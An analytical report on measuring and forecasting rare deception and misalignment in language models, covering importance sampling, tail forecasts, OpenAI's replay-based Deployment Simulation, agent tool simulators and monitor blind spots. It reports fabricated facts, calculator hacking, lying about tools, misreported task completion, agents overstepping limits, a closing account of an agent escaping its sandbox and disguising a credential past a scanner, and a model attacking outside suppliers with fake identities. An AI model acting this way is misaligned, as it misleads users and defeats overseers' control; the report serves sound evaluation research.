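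weight = probability under the ordinary model / probability under the steered model

Suppose the ordinary model gives one deceptive answer in 10,000 attempts at a prompt and the steered model gives one in 10. If steering makes each deceptive answer 1,000 times more likely, each gets a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 attempts with the steered model, the researcher would see about 50 deceptive answers, and 50 × (1/1,000) / 500 gives the ordinary model's rate of one in 10,000. The ordinary model would probably have produced none in 500 attempts.

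The weights can vary wildly if the steered model differs too much from the ordinary one, so Angell and colleagues blend the two models or let the steered model write only the beginning of an answer. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer attempts, and 500 attempts were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

One study tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when only its most likely reply was counted. With 10,000 replies sampled per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Testing each request once can therefore miss a great deal of low-probability misbehaviour.

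The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination (making up false information), which are closer to deception, but Angell and colleagues tested only two models, with 20 leading questions for each behaviour. They chose questions likely to elicit the behaviour because an ordinary safe prompt has a negligible chance of doing so, and they left estimates for typical user prompts to future work. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. They also relied on a judge model, which makes errors, and required access to the model's weights, which developers have but outside auditors usually lack.

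Small changes in wording also make a production rate hard to estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite the harmful requests without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is weak evidence of how the model will respond to the many other ways users might word the same request, so the developer still needs a representative sample of prompts.

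### Extrapolating beyond the sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of prompts to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model misbehaves in response to it. Even if no answer in the sample was bad, some prompts will have been more likely than others to produce a bad one.

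The largest of these probabilities tend to grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is. They then extend the line to estimate, from 1,000 prompts, the highest probability they would find among 100,000. This is similar to using several decades of river levels to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood.

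For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the method used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000. 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the settings tested for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

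Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, such as a model seeking power or avoiding being shut down. They used 100,000 invented instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and had the model choose between two actions in a written scenario. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instruction in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can write freely.

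The central assumption is that the sampled prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A developer could approximate this by sampling from recent logs, but not if users start giving the model new kinds of work. The line also has to stay straight beyond the data, and Jones and colleagues checked this only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the sample.

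*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. Optimising prompts to cause failures does only the first. It might turn up a prompt that no user would ever write, or miss one that thousands of users will.

These methods are better for warning of a rare failure than for measuring a reduction in it. If the forecasts for an old and a new model can each be wrong by a factor of ten, the ratio between them could be wrong by a factor of 100. The errors may partly cancel when a developer uses the same prompts for both models, but Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts of how much training reduces a behaviour. Importance sampling is more precise for a given prompt and could in principle show whether training reduced deception on that prompt. To get an estimate for production, a developer would have to repeat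 it across a representative set of real conversations, with a judge that can still detect the deception.

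## How well do replayed conversations predict deception after release?

Developers can count deception in production logs only after they release a model, which is too late to affect the release decision. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is meant to estimate the rate of deception beforehand by having the unreleased model answer real messages that people sent to its predecessor. In June 2026, OpenAI published these forecasts for three GPT-5-series models alongside the rates it had measured in ChatGPT conversations.

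The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough to tell common faults from rare ones, but the rates of many faults change by less than this from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the only one of the three models whose forecasts OpenAI fixed without knowing the outcome, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same. They predicted that five kinds of deception would become less common, but two of the five became more common.

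### From calculator hacking to a forecast

Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll of OpenAI published an early version of the method in December 2025, in a post called *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, introduced a fault that the company had not been tracking. In this fault, called calculator hacking, the model does a sum in its browser and presents it as a search. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, which means satisfying whatever training rewards without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in its forecasting study.

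Calculator hacking shows why staged tests are a weak way to find new faults. Somebody has to think of a fault before writing a scenario for it, and few people would have thought of this one. Replaying ordinary conversations can reveal faults nobody predicted, because it gives the new model thousands of chances to behave unexpectedly.

OpenAI first tried the method as part of a release in March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the trial as a pilot based on earlier OpenAI research, which had reported calculator hacking and needless requests for confirmation as deceptive behaviours in GPT-5.1. OpenAI used the pilot mainly to look for serious deterioration, and concluded that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in misaligned behaviour, especially in the most concerning categories.

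Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to look up the rainfall in three cities and work out the average. To replay the conversation with GPT-5.4, OpenAI removes identifying details and discards GPT-5.2's answer to that request, but keeps the request and everything before it, including any earlier answers from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 then writes its own answer, in conditions as close to the live product as OpenAI can make them.

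In the third step, an automated audit searches all the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list. OpenAI adds the important ones, freezes the graders' instructions, and counts how many answers show each kind. The share of replayed answers that show each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, OpenAI runs the same graders on its real conversations and compares the two rates.

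The same graders label the replayed and production conversations, so a close match shows that OpenAI correctly predicted what its graders would flag. The forecast can look accurate even if the graders miss some form of deception, because they miss it both before and after release.

Williams and colleagues applied this procedure to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and around 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment, eight cover deception and closely related faults, and one covers reasoning that refers to being in an evaluation.

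### Whether a fault becomes more or less common

The replays were best at predicting the direction of large changes. In 84% of cases where the rate of a fault changed at least 1.5-fold in production, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues also compared the replays with challenging prompts, which OpenAI selects because earlier models failed on them. In the categories that both methods cover, the replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts.

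Three of the challenging prompts' six errors come from extremism, where the prompts' scores were all zero and so in effect predicted no change. Counting these as failures is fair, but without them the replays are right in nine out of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven out of ten. That is a much narrower lead, based on very few cases.

For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the replays had no advantage. They predicted the direction correctly in 8 of 14 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 9. Neither is much better than chance, although many of these changes were so small that their direction hardly matters.

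The comparison also leaves out deception, because OpenAI's challenging prompts cover only disallowed content. Williams and colleagues didn't compare their replays with staged tests either, such as those with broken tools or missing images. Their 92% is good evidence that unselected conversations predict changes in disallowed content better than selected ones do, but it doesn't show that a replay would have predicted GPT-5.2's fall in deception, which the staged tests missed.

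How they calculated the direction of change also matters. They compared the new model's replayed rate with the old model's replayed rate, not with its production rate. In the replays, harassment barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 37.6 to 36.5 per 100,000 answers. Production rates were much higher and rose from 56.0 to 63.4. A developer who compared the forecast of 36.5 with the known production rate of 56.0 would have expected harassment to fall by 35%. Most of that apparent fall came from the replays, which tended to produce too little harassment whichever model wrote the answers.

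Comparing one model's replays with another's cancels any bias that affects both models equally, so it is the better way to judge whether deception will rise or fall. But it doesn't predict the actual rate, so a developer who wants to know how many users will receive a false answer still has to rely on the uncorrected replay estimate.

### The forecast for GPT-5.4's deception

The next table shows rates for GPT-5.4 in the eight deception categories, in cases per 100,000 answers. The last two columns compare the forecast and the outcome with GPT-5.2's production rate.

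| Category | GPT-5.2, production | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, production | Forecast change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless requests for confirmation ("confirmation hacking") | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 2.0-fold fall | 2.6-fold fall |
| False claims of background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.3-fold fall | 1.9-fold fall |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 3.2-fold fall | 1.4-fold fall |
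| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.1-fold fall | 1.2-fold rise |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 6.5-fold fall | 3.2-fold rise |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 3.0-fold rise | 3.2-fold rise |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4-fold rise | almost none |
| Misrepresented work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1-fold rise | almost none |

The method succeeded most clearly in predicting lies about tools. These lies became three times as common, and the replays predicted the new rate to within 5%. A forecast based on GPT-5.2's record would have been far too low.

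The forecast reductions are less reassuring. Confirmation hacking and claims of background work had the two smallest forecast reductions, and both fell by more than forecast. The other three forecasts were too optimistic. Claims of real-world experiences, such as a model saying that it has eaten at a restaurant, fell 1.4-fold rather than the forecast threefold, and fabricated facts and calculator hacking increased instead of falling.

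Replaying conversations probably causes some of these apparent reductions, as it did for harassment. Williams and colleagues tabulate the old model's replayed rates only for disallowed content, so their tables don't give the corrected comparison for each kind of deception. The forecast for fabricated facts also relies on one of OpenAI's weaker graders. The company later said that this grader has lower precision for that category and that removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives.

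The forecast errors partly cancel when the eight categories are added together. The rates sum to about 954 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the forecast sum was 997 and the actual sum was 1,131, which is 19% higher than for GPT-5.2. One answer can fall into two categories, so these sums may count some answers twice. The replays correctly predicted that deception as a whole would rise, but were wrong about how it would divide into types.

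### The assumption that nothing changes

A forecast is useful only if it beats what a developer could have guessed without it. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues committed to comparing their forecasts with the simplest guess, that every fault would stay as common as it was with GPT-5.2.

They scored both sets of predictions by how surprising each made the actual counts. For a predicted rate p and K cases in N answers, the score is

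−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. The forecast for calculator hacking implied about 12 cases in 700,000 answers. GPT-5.2's rate implied 77, and the actual rate corresponds to nearly 250. Both predictions were too low, but the replays made the outcome far more surprising and so received a much worse score.

The replays scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, the replays would do at least this well by chance about two times in three. The test therefore gave no support to the claim that the replays were better, though it doesn't show that they were worse.

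The deception categories determined that result. Across the 11 kinds of disallowed content, gains and losses almost cancelled out. In the other categories, the replays' loss on fabricated facts roughly offset their gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. This kind of score gives the most weight to common faults, most of which here are forms of deception.

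The replays and the assumption of no change also have similar median errors, both about 1.5-fold across all 20 categories, based on the published rates for GPT-5.4. The replays' largest error was a factor of 21, on calculator hacking, while the no-change assumption was never wrong by much more than a factor of five. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easier to achieve when some faults are a hundred times as common as others.

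They give two reasons for the disappointing comparison. Many faults were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, and the replays have a bias that matters most when rates change little. The replays came closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most for a release decision, and a developer who assumes no change will never predict one. But before release, a developer has only a list of predicted changes, some real and some produced by the replay, and doesn't know which are which. Testing the replays only on categories that turned out to change by at least 1.5-fold also favours them, because the no-change assumption is wrong by at least that much on every one. For the deception categories, the replays predicted five changes of at least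 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's production rates, and two of those rates moved in the opposite direction.

### The revision after release

The researchers publicly filed their GPT-5.4 predictions before seeing the results, so OpenAI's summary of the work is correct to call them pre-registered. However, the forecasts in the main analysis differ from the ones that existed when GPT-5.4 came out.

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026 and say this was before the release. Their measurement window and the date on the system card both imply a release on 5 March, so the order may depend on the time zone. They then made the replays more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the GPT-5.4 results used for scoring. The revision changed the predicted rates but not the categories, the measurement period or the statistical tests.

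After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against. One was in the calculation that turned challenging-prompt scores into predicted rates. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The version of their paper on OpenAI's website reports the result of the comparison at each stage.

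| Forecasts | Better than no change | p-value | Better than challenging prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The copying error made the method look more accurate than it was. With the incorrect starting rate of 74, the forecast of 127.2 for fabricated facts appears to predict a rise that did occur. With the correct starting rate, the same forecast predicts that the rate would halve, which did not happen. Williams and colleagues disclosed both errors, although each correction weakened their case. They say that the final p-value of 0.047 against challenging prompts should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

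The revised forecasts are a fair test of the improved method because the team made them before seeing the results, but they don't measure how accurate OpenAI's forecasts were when it released the model. Compared with assuming no change, the March forecasts did no better than the final ones. At least one of OpenAI's pre-release figures was more accurate than its replacement. The system card put GPT-5.4's harassment rate at about 47 per 100,000, the revised forecast was 36.5, and the actual rate was 63.4.

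### Two sources of error

A replay can go wrong because the conversations are out of date or because the model behaves differently in the replay from how it behaves in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment as well as from GPT-5.2's. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ actual rate)

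The first two rates both come from replays, so the first ratio measures the effect of using old conversations. The second ratio would be 1 if replaying a conversation gave the same results as the live product. Errors from these two sources can cancel out. If old conversations doubled the measured rate of a fault and the replay environment halved it, the forecast would be accurate despite both errors.

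Most of the largest errors came from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed answers with different software than ChatGPT runs on, a problem they say they have since fixed.

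Calculator hacking is an obvious candidate for such an error, because it can only happen if the model has a browser tool and chooses to use it for arithmetic. A small difference in how the replay presents the tool could remove most of the opportunities. A model that reads a long essay and overstates how carefully it checked the argument needs no tool at all. This may be why the forecast for misrepresented work completion was within 10% of the actual rate. It can't be the whole explanation, because lying about tools also depends on tools and the forecast for it was very good. (The problem is harder for coding agents, which change files as they work.)

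Developers can improve the simulated environment, but they can't know what people will ask next month. School holidays, news events and new features change the mix of requests. People can also give a more capable model work that they never gave its predecessor, so old conversations contain no examples of it. The 2.5-fold estimate comes from one change of model within a single product line, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a new model were suddenly much more capable. They sampled conversations from the whole of each earlier deployment and now think that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

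Another possible weakness is that a replay covers only one answer from the new model. A user who doubts a claim may challenge it, and the model might then admit the claim was false or make up another to support it, but the replay ends before this can happen. The earlier answers in the conversation also come from the old model, so the replay doesn't test how the new model behaves after making a false statement itself.

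The effect on the rates in this study seems to have been modest. GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier answers and its users' reactions, so the comparison between old and new conversations already captures much of the difference. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. But a rate per answer gives little information about how a deception develops. Two models could each give one false answer in 1,000, even if one admitted the falsehood as soon as the user asked and the other kept defending it.

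### Finding a fault that nobody has listed

OpenAI reports that its automated audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. It ran this check after the release, when it already knew there was a problem to find, and the problem was relatively common. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

Researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at or above the lowest rate they could detect, about 0.003% of answers. The audit of its production traffic found nothing new.

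The 0.003% floor applies to conversations that have already taken place. Before release, researchers can search only replayed answers, so the floor also depends on how faithful the replay is. Suppose calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4. At the forecast rate of 1.7 in 100,000, a replay of 200,000 conversations would have contained three or four cases, fewer than the ten that the researchers assume are needed to notice a new fault. Among real users, the fault would have appeared at a rate of 35 in 100,000, about 12 times the floor. A clean audit before release is therefore weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, especially for faults that involve tools.

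### Replays by outside auditors

Only OpenAI has access to recent ChatGPT conversations, so nobody else can repeat these forecasts with the same data. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a set of conversations collected in 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if they agreed to have their anonymised conversations published.

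GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final answer for each of 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The fault rates in these answers differed from the later production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but would still mislead an auditor in more than a third of comparisons.

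An average error of 2.4-fold is surprisingly low for conversations that were at least two years old and written for much weaker models. With that accuracy, an auditor could tell that a model fabricates facts far more often than it falsely claims to be working in the background, but could not confirm a 1.5-fold reduction in either. The sample is also small for rare faults. At GPT-5.4's rate, 100,000 conversations would include only about eight false claims of background work.

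Outside auditors usually can't read a model's full chain of thought, and they have no production rates to check their forecasts against. Williams and colleagues could measure the accuracy of forecasts from WildChat only because they had OpenAI's private data. They caution that WildChat, a collection of old ChatGPT conversations, may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of its competitors' models. Other developers would have to publish similar comparisons before an auditor could rely on WildChat to rank models from different companies.

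### Forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but it has not been able to check all of them. In April 2026, it predicted that some deception rates would be higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 and others lower. It called the method "still experimental" and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. The forecast included a rise in fabricated facts, which the company thought might be a false alarm caused by the removal of personal details.

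GPT-5.5's production rates should have provided a second blind test. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains that the company had since changed the replay method so much that these rates were no longer fully comparable with the forecasts, so it could not validate the forecasts fairly. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future. The changes may well have improved the method, but OpenAI lists being able to check forecasts after release as one of the method's main benefits, and its procedure calls for running the same frozen graders before and after. As of July, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only model for which OpenAI had fixed its forecasts blind and then scored them.

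The July card contains a partial check. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer messages from its own deployment and compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had done there. The median error for disallowed content was 1.2-fold, and most of the errors were within the range expected by chance. The median error for misaligned behaviour was 1.5-fold, and several of the errors were too large for chance to explain. Deception remains harder to replay accurately than disallowed content, even when the conversations are held constant.

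For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same card forecasts a 10% reduction in concealed uncertainty and a reduction of about 30% in misrepresented work completion, compared with GPT-5.5. OpenAI compared replays with replays for both figures, which removes any bias that the two models share. It treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for testing many categories. With nine categories, as in the earlier study, about one significant change could appear by chance.

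A 30% fall is a 1.4-fold reduction. In the earlier study, replays did little better than chance at predicting the direction of changes that small, although that result comes from disallowed content and an older version of the method. OpenAI also saw no calculator hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol's replayed answers. That may not hold among users, since the previous published forecast for calculator hacking was also close to zero.

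OpenAI updated the ChatGPT versions of GPT-5.6 in August. The system card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on Deployment Simulation, but it reports another mismatch between tests and production traffic, on self-harm. In long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for the new version of Sol. When OpenAI tried the new model on real users, it saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm, and it said it would investigate the difference.

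## Does the answer change for agents that use tools?

The largest error in the chat replays was on calculator hacking, a fault that can occur only when the model has a tool. An agent is a model that uses tools to do a whole task. It opens files, runs programs, searches the web and then reports what it did. OpenAI could not safely replay this kind of work until it had simulated the tools.

The replays suggest that the pattern seen in chat also holds for agents. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, misbehaviour fell in the replays and in most of the staged tests, but much less in the replays. The agent incidents of 2026 raise a different problem, because OpenAI's existing tests had missed some of the behaviour involved, and in one case the agent told its user exactly what it was doing.

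### Long tasks on live systems

Williams and colleagues point out that a single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Something can go wrong at each one, and the agent can leave it out of its final report. Users often rely on that report because checking the work would take nearly as long as doing it.

The length of a task also affects how large a reduction looks. If an agent misreports each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false report in *n* steps is

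1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose training cuts *p* tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. In tasks of 300 steps, the share with at least one false report falls from 95% to 26%, which is only a 3.7-fold reduction. If *p* had started at 0.01%, the reduction per task would have been almost tenfold. A developer who measures deception on short tasks may therefore expect too much on long ones, even if the model behaves the same way at every step. (Real steps are not independent, since an agent that hides one failure may have to hide others that follow from it.)

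Behaviour can also change during a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a barrier, while a newer model built for long tasks often kept looking for a way around it.

Replaying a chat only requires the model to generate text, but replaying an agent's task also requires the files, databases and online services the agent acted on. Researchers often can't recreate all of these as they were when the original task ran. If they connected an unreleased model to the live systems instead, it could leak data or damage something during the test.

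### A simulator for the tools

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They sampled uniformly from those for which they had the complete state of the code. These tasks came from internal use, not production traffic, and staff at an AI company may give an agent different work than its customers do.

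Suppose an employee asked GPT-5.4 why a nightly job kept failing. In the replay, GPT-5.5 receives the same question and makes a tool call to read the job's log. The simulator writes the result of that call without contacting the real server.

The simulator can use four sources of information. It has the original run, so if GPT-5.4 opens a log that was also opened there, the simulator can return the same text. It has a copy of the code from the time of that run and can run commands on it in an isolated container. It can check a database of tool calls from other conversations to see what such a log usually looks like. It also has read-only access to network services, so it can find out what a request would probably have returned.

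The original run also helps the simulator reproduce temporary outages and failed connections. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulator whose tools always worked would leave out many of the situations in which agents might lie.

To test the simulator's realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated ending to the same task in random order. The simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the four kinds of information and 49.5% of the time with all four, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the instructions for the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, which made the test harder to pass, but a more capable judge might still notice differences.

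### Convincing runs and equal rates

A simulation can fool a judge and still give the wrong rate of deception. Suppose a share *s* of the pairs contain a sign that always gives away the real run, and the judge guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

s + (1 − s) / 2

If the simulated run fools the judge 49.5% of the time, the judge is right 50.5% of the time, so *s* is 1%. A simulator that never reproduces something found in 1% of real runs could get this result. If it left out the kind of tool failure that leads agents to lie, the simulation could look almost perfect and miss most of the deception. A simulation can also be easy to detect but still capture the deception, because a judge might recognise simulated runs by a formatting quirk that has no effect on how the agent behaves.

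As with the chat replays, OpenAI tested the rates more directly by having GPT-5.4 replay its own tasks. It reports that the rates of misbehaviour matched "just about, within error bars".

This check favours the simulator, however, because GPT-5.4 probably repeated many of its original steps, which let the simulator copy many of the original responses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run is less useful when a new model takes a substantially different path. A new model that misbehaves in a new way is likely to take such a path, so the simulator may be least reliable for new kinds of misbehaviour, which are the most important to forecast.

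### GPT-5.5 in simulated internal use

For the GPT-5.5 release, OpenAI took unfinished tasks from internal use of GPT-5.4 and a pre-final version of GPT-5.5, then had both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue each one. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in several categories, according to OpenAI's monitor, but only 0.01% of each model's cases were graded at severity 3 and none at severity 4.

OpenAI later defined severity 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

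Both models have a published serious misbehavior rate of 0.01%, but one could have misbehaved seriously twice as often as the other. If the comparison used all 120,000 tasks, each rate would represent about 12 cases, and any count from about 6 to 18 would round to the same figure.

OpenAI also sorted the flagged cases by what the user wanted and what the model did. GPT-5.5 was significantly more likely to act as though existing work was its own, to ignore limits on what code it could change, and to start making changes when the user had only asked a question. Only the first is clearly deception. The overall misalignment rate could therefore rise because an agent more often did things the user hadn't asked for or allowed, even if its reports were no less honest.

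The monitor was very good at recognising familiar misbehaviour, catching 100% and 99.1% of the cases in two collections of sabotage attempts. OpenAI also ran it ten times on each of 21 real internal transcripts that the company had labelled severity 3, and it graded them severity 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. It gave 63 borderline cases severity 3 or higher 69% of the time, although it graded 98.2% of them severity 2 or higher.

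To test how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions and ran it again. The monitor still graded 95% of the severity 3 cases as at least severity 2, but graded fewer than half as severity 3. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases graded 3 or 4, so they would probably not have seen most cases of a serious new fault. OpenAI says it is developing further checks to flag unusual low-severity cases for reviewers.

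Employee reports provide a partial check on what a live monitor misses. According to AINews, a monitor based on GPT-5.4 reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs and found every incident employees had reported, and others they had not. This is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about misbehaviour that neither the employees nor the monitor noticed.

### GPT-6 Astra in tests and replays

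GPT-6 Astra allows a more direct comparison between staged tests and replayed agent tasks. OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above and Astra received 34, a 2.1-fold reduction. If the counts are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 1.4-fold to 3.2-fold, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

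The next table compares this with other results OpenAI published for the two models. For two of the staged tests, the system card's text gives only the ratio.

| Measure | Sol | Astra | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data labels in Apollo Research's simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% | about 210 |
| Failure to admit that the search tool was unavailable | – | – | 10 |
| Misleading final reports on selected coding tasks | – | – | 4 |
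| Misaligned outcomes in workplace tests, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| The same workplace tests, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Replayed internal tasks, severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% | 2.1 |
| Replayed internal tasks, severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | 1.4 |

Every reduction in the staged tests is larger than either reduction in the replays. Only the first three rows measure deception specifically, but the last row probably comes closest to everyday deception, because OpenAI describes overstated confidence and false claims of success as typical low-severity faults. Flags associated with deception were among those that fell. If they fell by about as much as low-severity flags overall, a developer who expected the fourfold reduction on coding tasks to appear in ordinary internal use would have been far too optimistic.

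The workplace tests suggest one reason. A confirmation policy, which users get by default, tells the agent when to stop and ask the user for approval. It reduced Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% but made little difference to Astra, which already had a low rate. The policy therefore halved the apparent improvement from Sol to Astra. OpenAI's products also normally include instructions that discourage deception. OpenAI left these out of its coding and search tests, but the replays used Codex's normal instructions. If those instructions already prevented much of Sol's deception in real work, there was less deception left for Astra to reduce.

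Apollo's result needs particular caution because Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of its samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo also had little time for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

The replays were also less realistic than before. The judge, this time GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook Astra's simulated runs for real ones in 42.6% of comparisons. By the same formula, about 15% of the pairs would have contained a sign of which run was real, though some of those signs may have come from differences between the models rather than from the simulator. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had 57% fewer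 severity 3 flags. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the reduction, but the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less.

One outside test pointed in the opposite direction. The UK's AI Security Institute put models in simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack software suppliers outside the exercise. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive the software's developers.

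The wording of the task made a large difference. In results that OpenAI included in the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited it. The institute cautioned that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, which may have affected its actions. Even so, a developer relying only on OpenAI's staged tests would have expected Astra to stay within its limits more reliably than Sol in every setting.

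### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI reported incidents from its employees' use of an unreleased model built for very long tasks. In one, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal channel, but it followed conflicting instructions from a public benchmark, spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment, and published the results. In another, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and disguised a credential to get past a security scanner.

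In the second case, the model told the user that it was circumventing the scanner, and its reasoning matched this answer. The answer therefore wasn't deceptive by OpenAI's definition, although the model's actions were plainly unacceptable. A developer that measured only deception could reduce it to zero, confirm this in production and still have an agent that ignored its restrictions.

OpenAI says its pre-release evaluations missed these failures. Its account gives no scores for the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed tests for similar behaviour or OpenAI had no such tests. Earlier models had usually given up at the same barriers, so OpenAI would have had less reason to test what an agent does after an hour of failed attempts.

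OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model further. It reports that the agent's improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, but it published no rates from before and after to support this claim. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it, and gave users a better view of the agent's actions. Any of these changes could have contributed to the reported improvement in use.

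OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. The test was only approximate because the model did not always repeat its original actions. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

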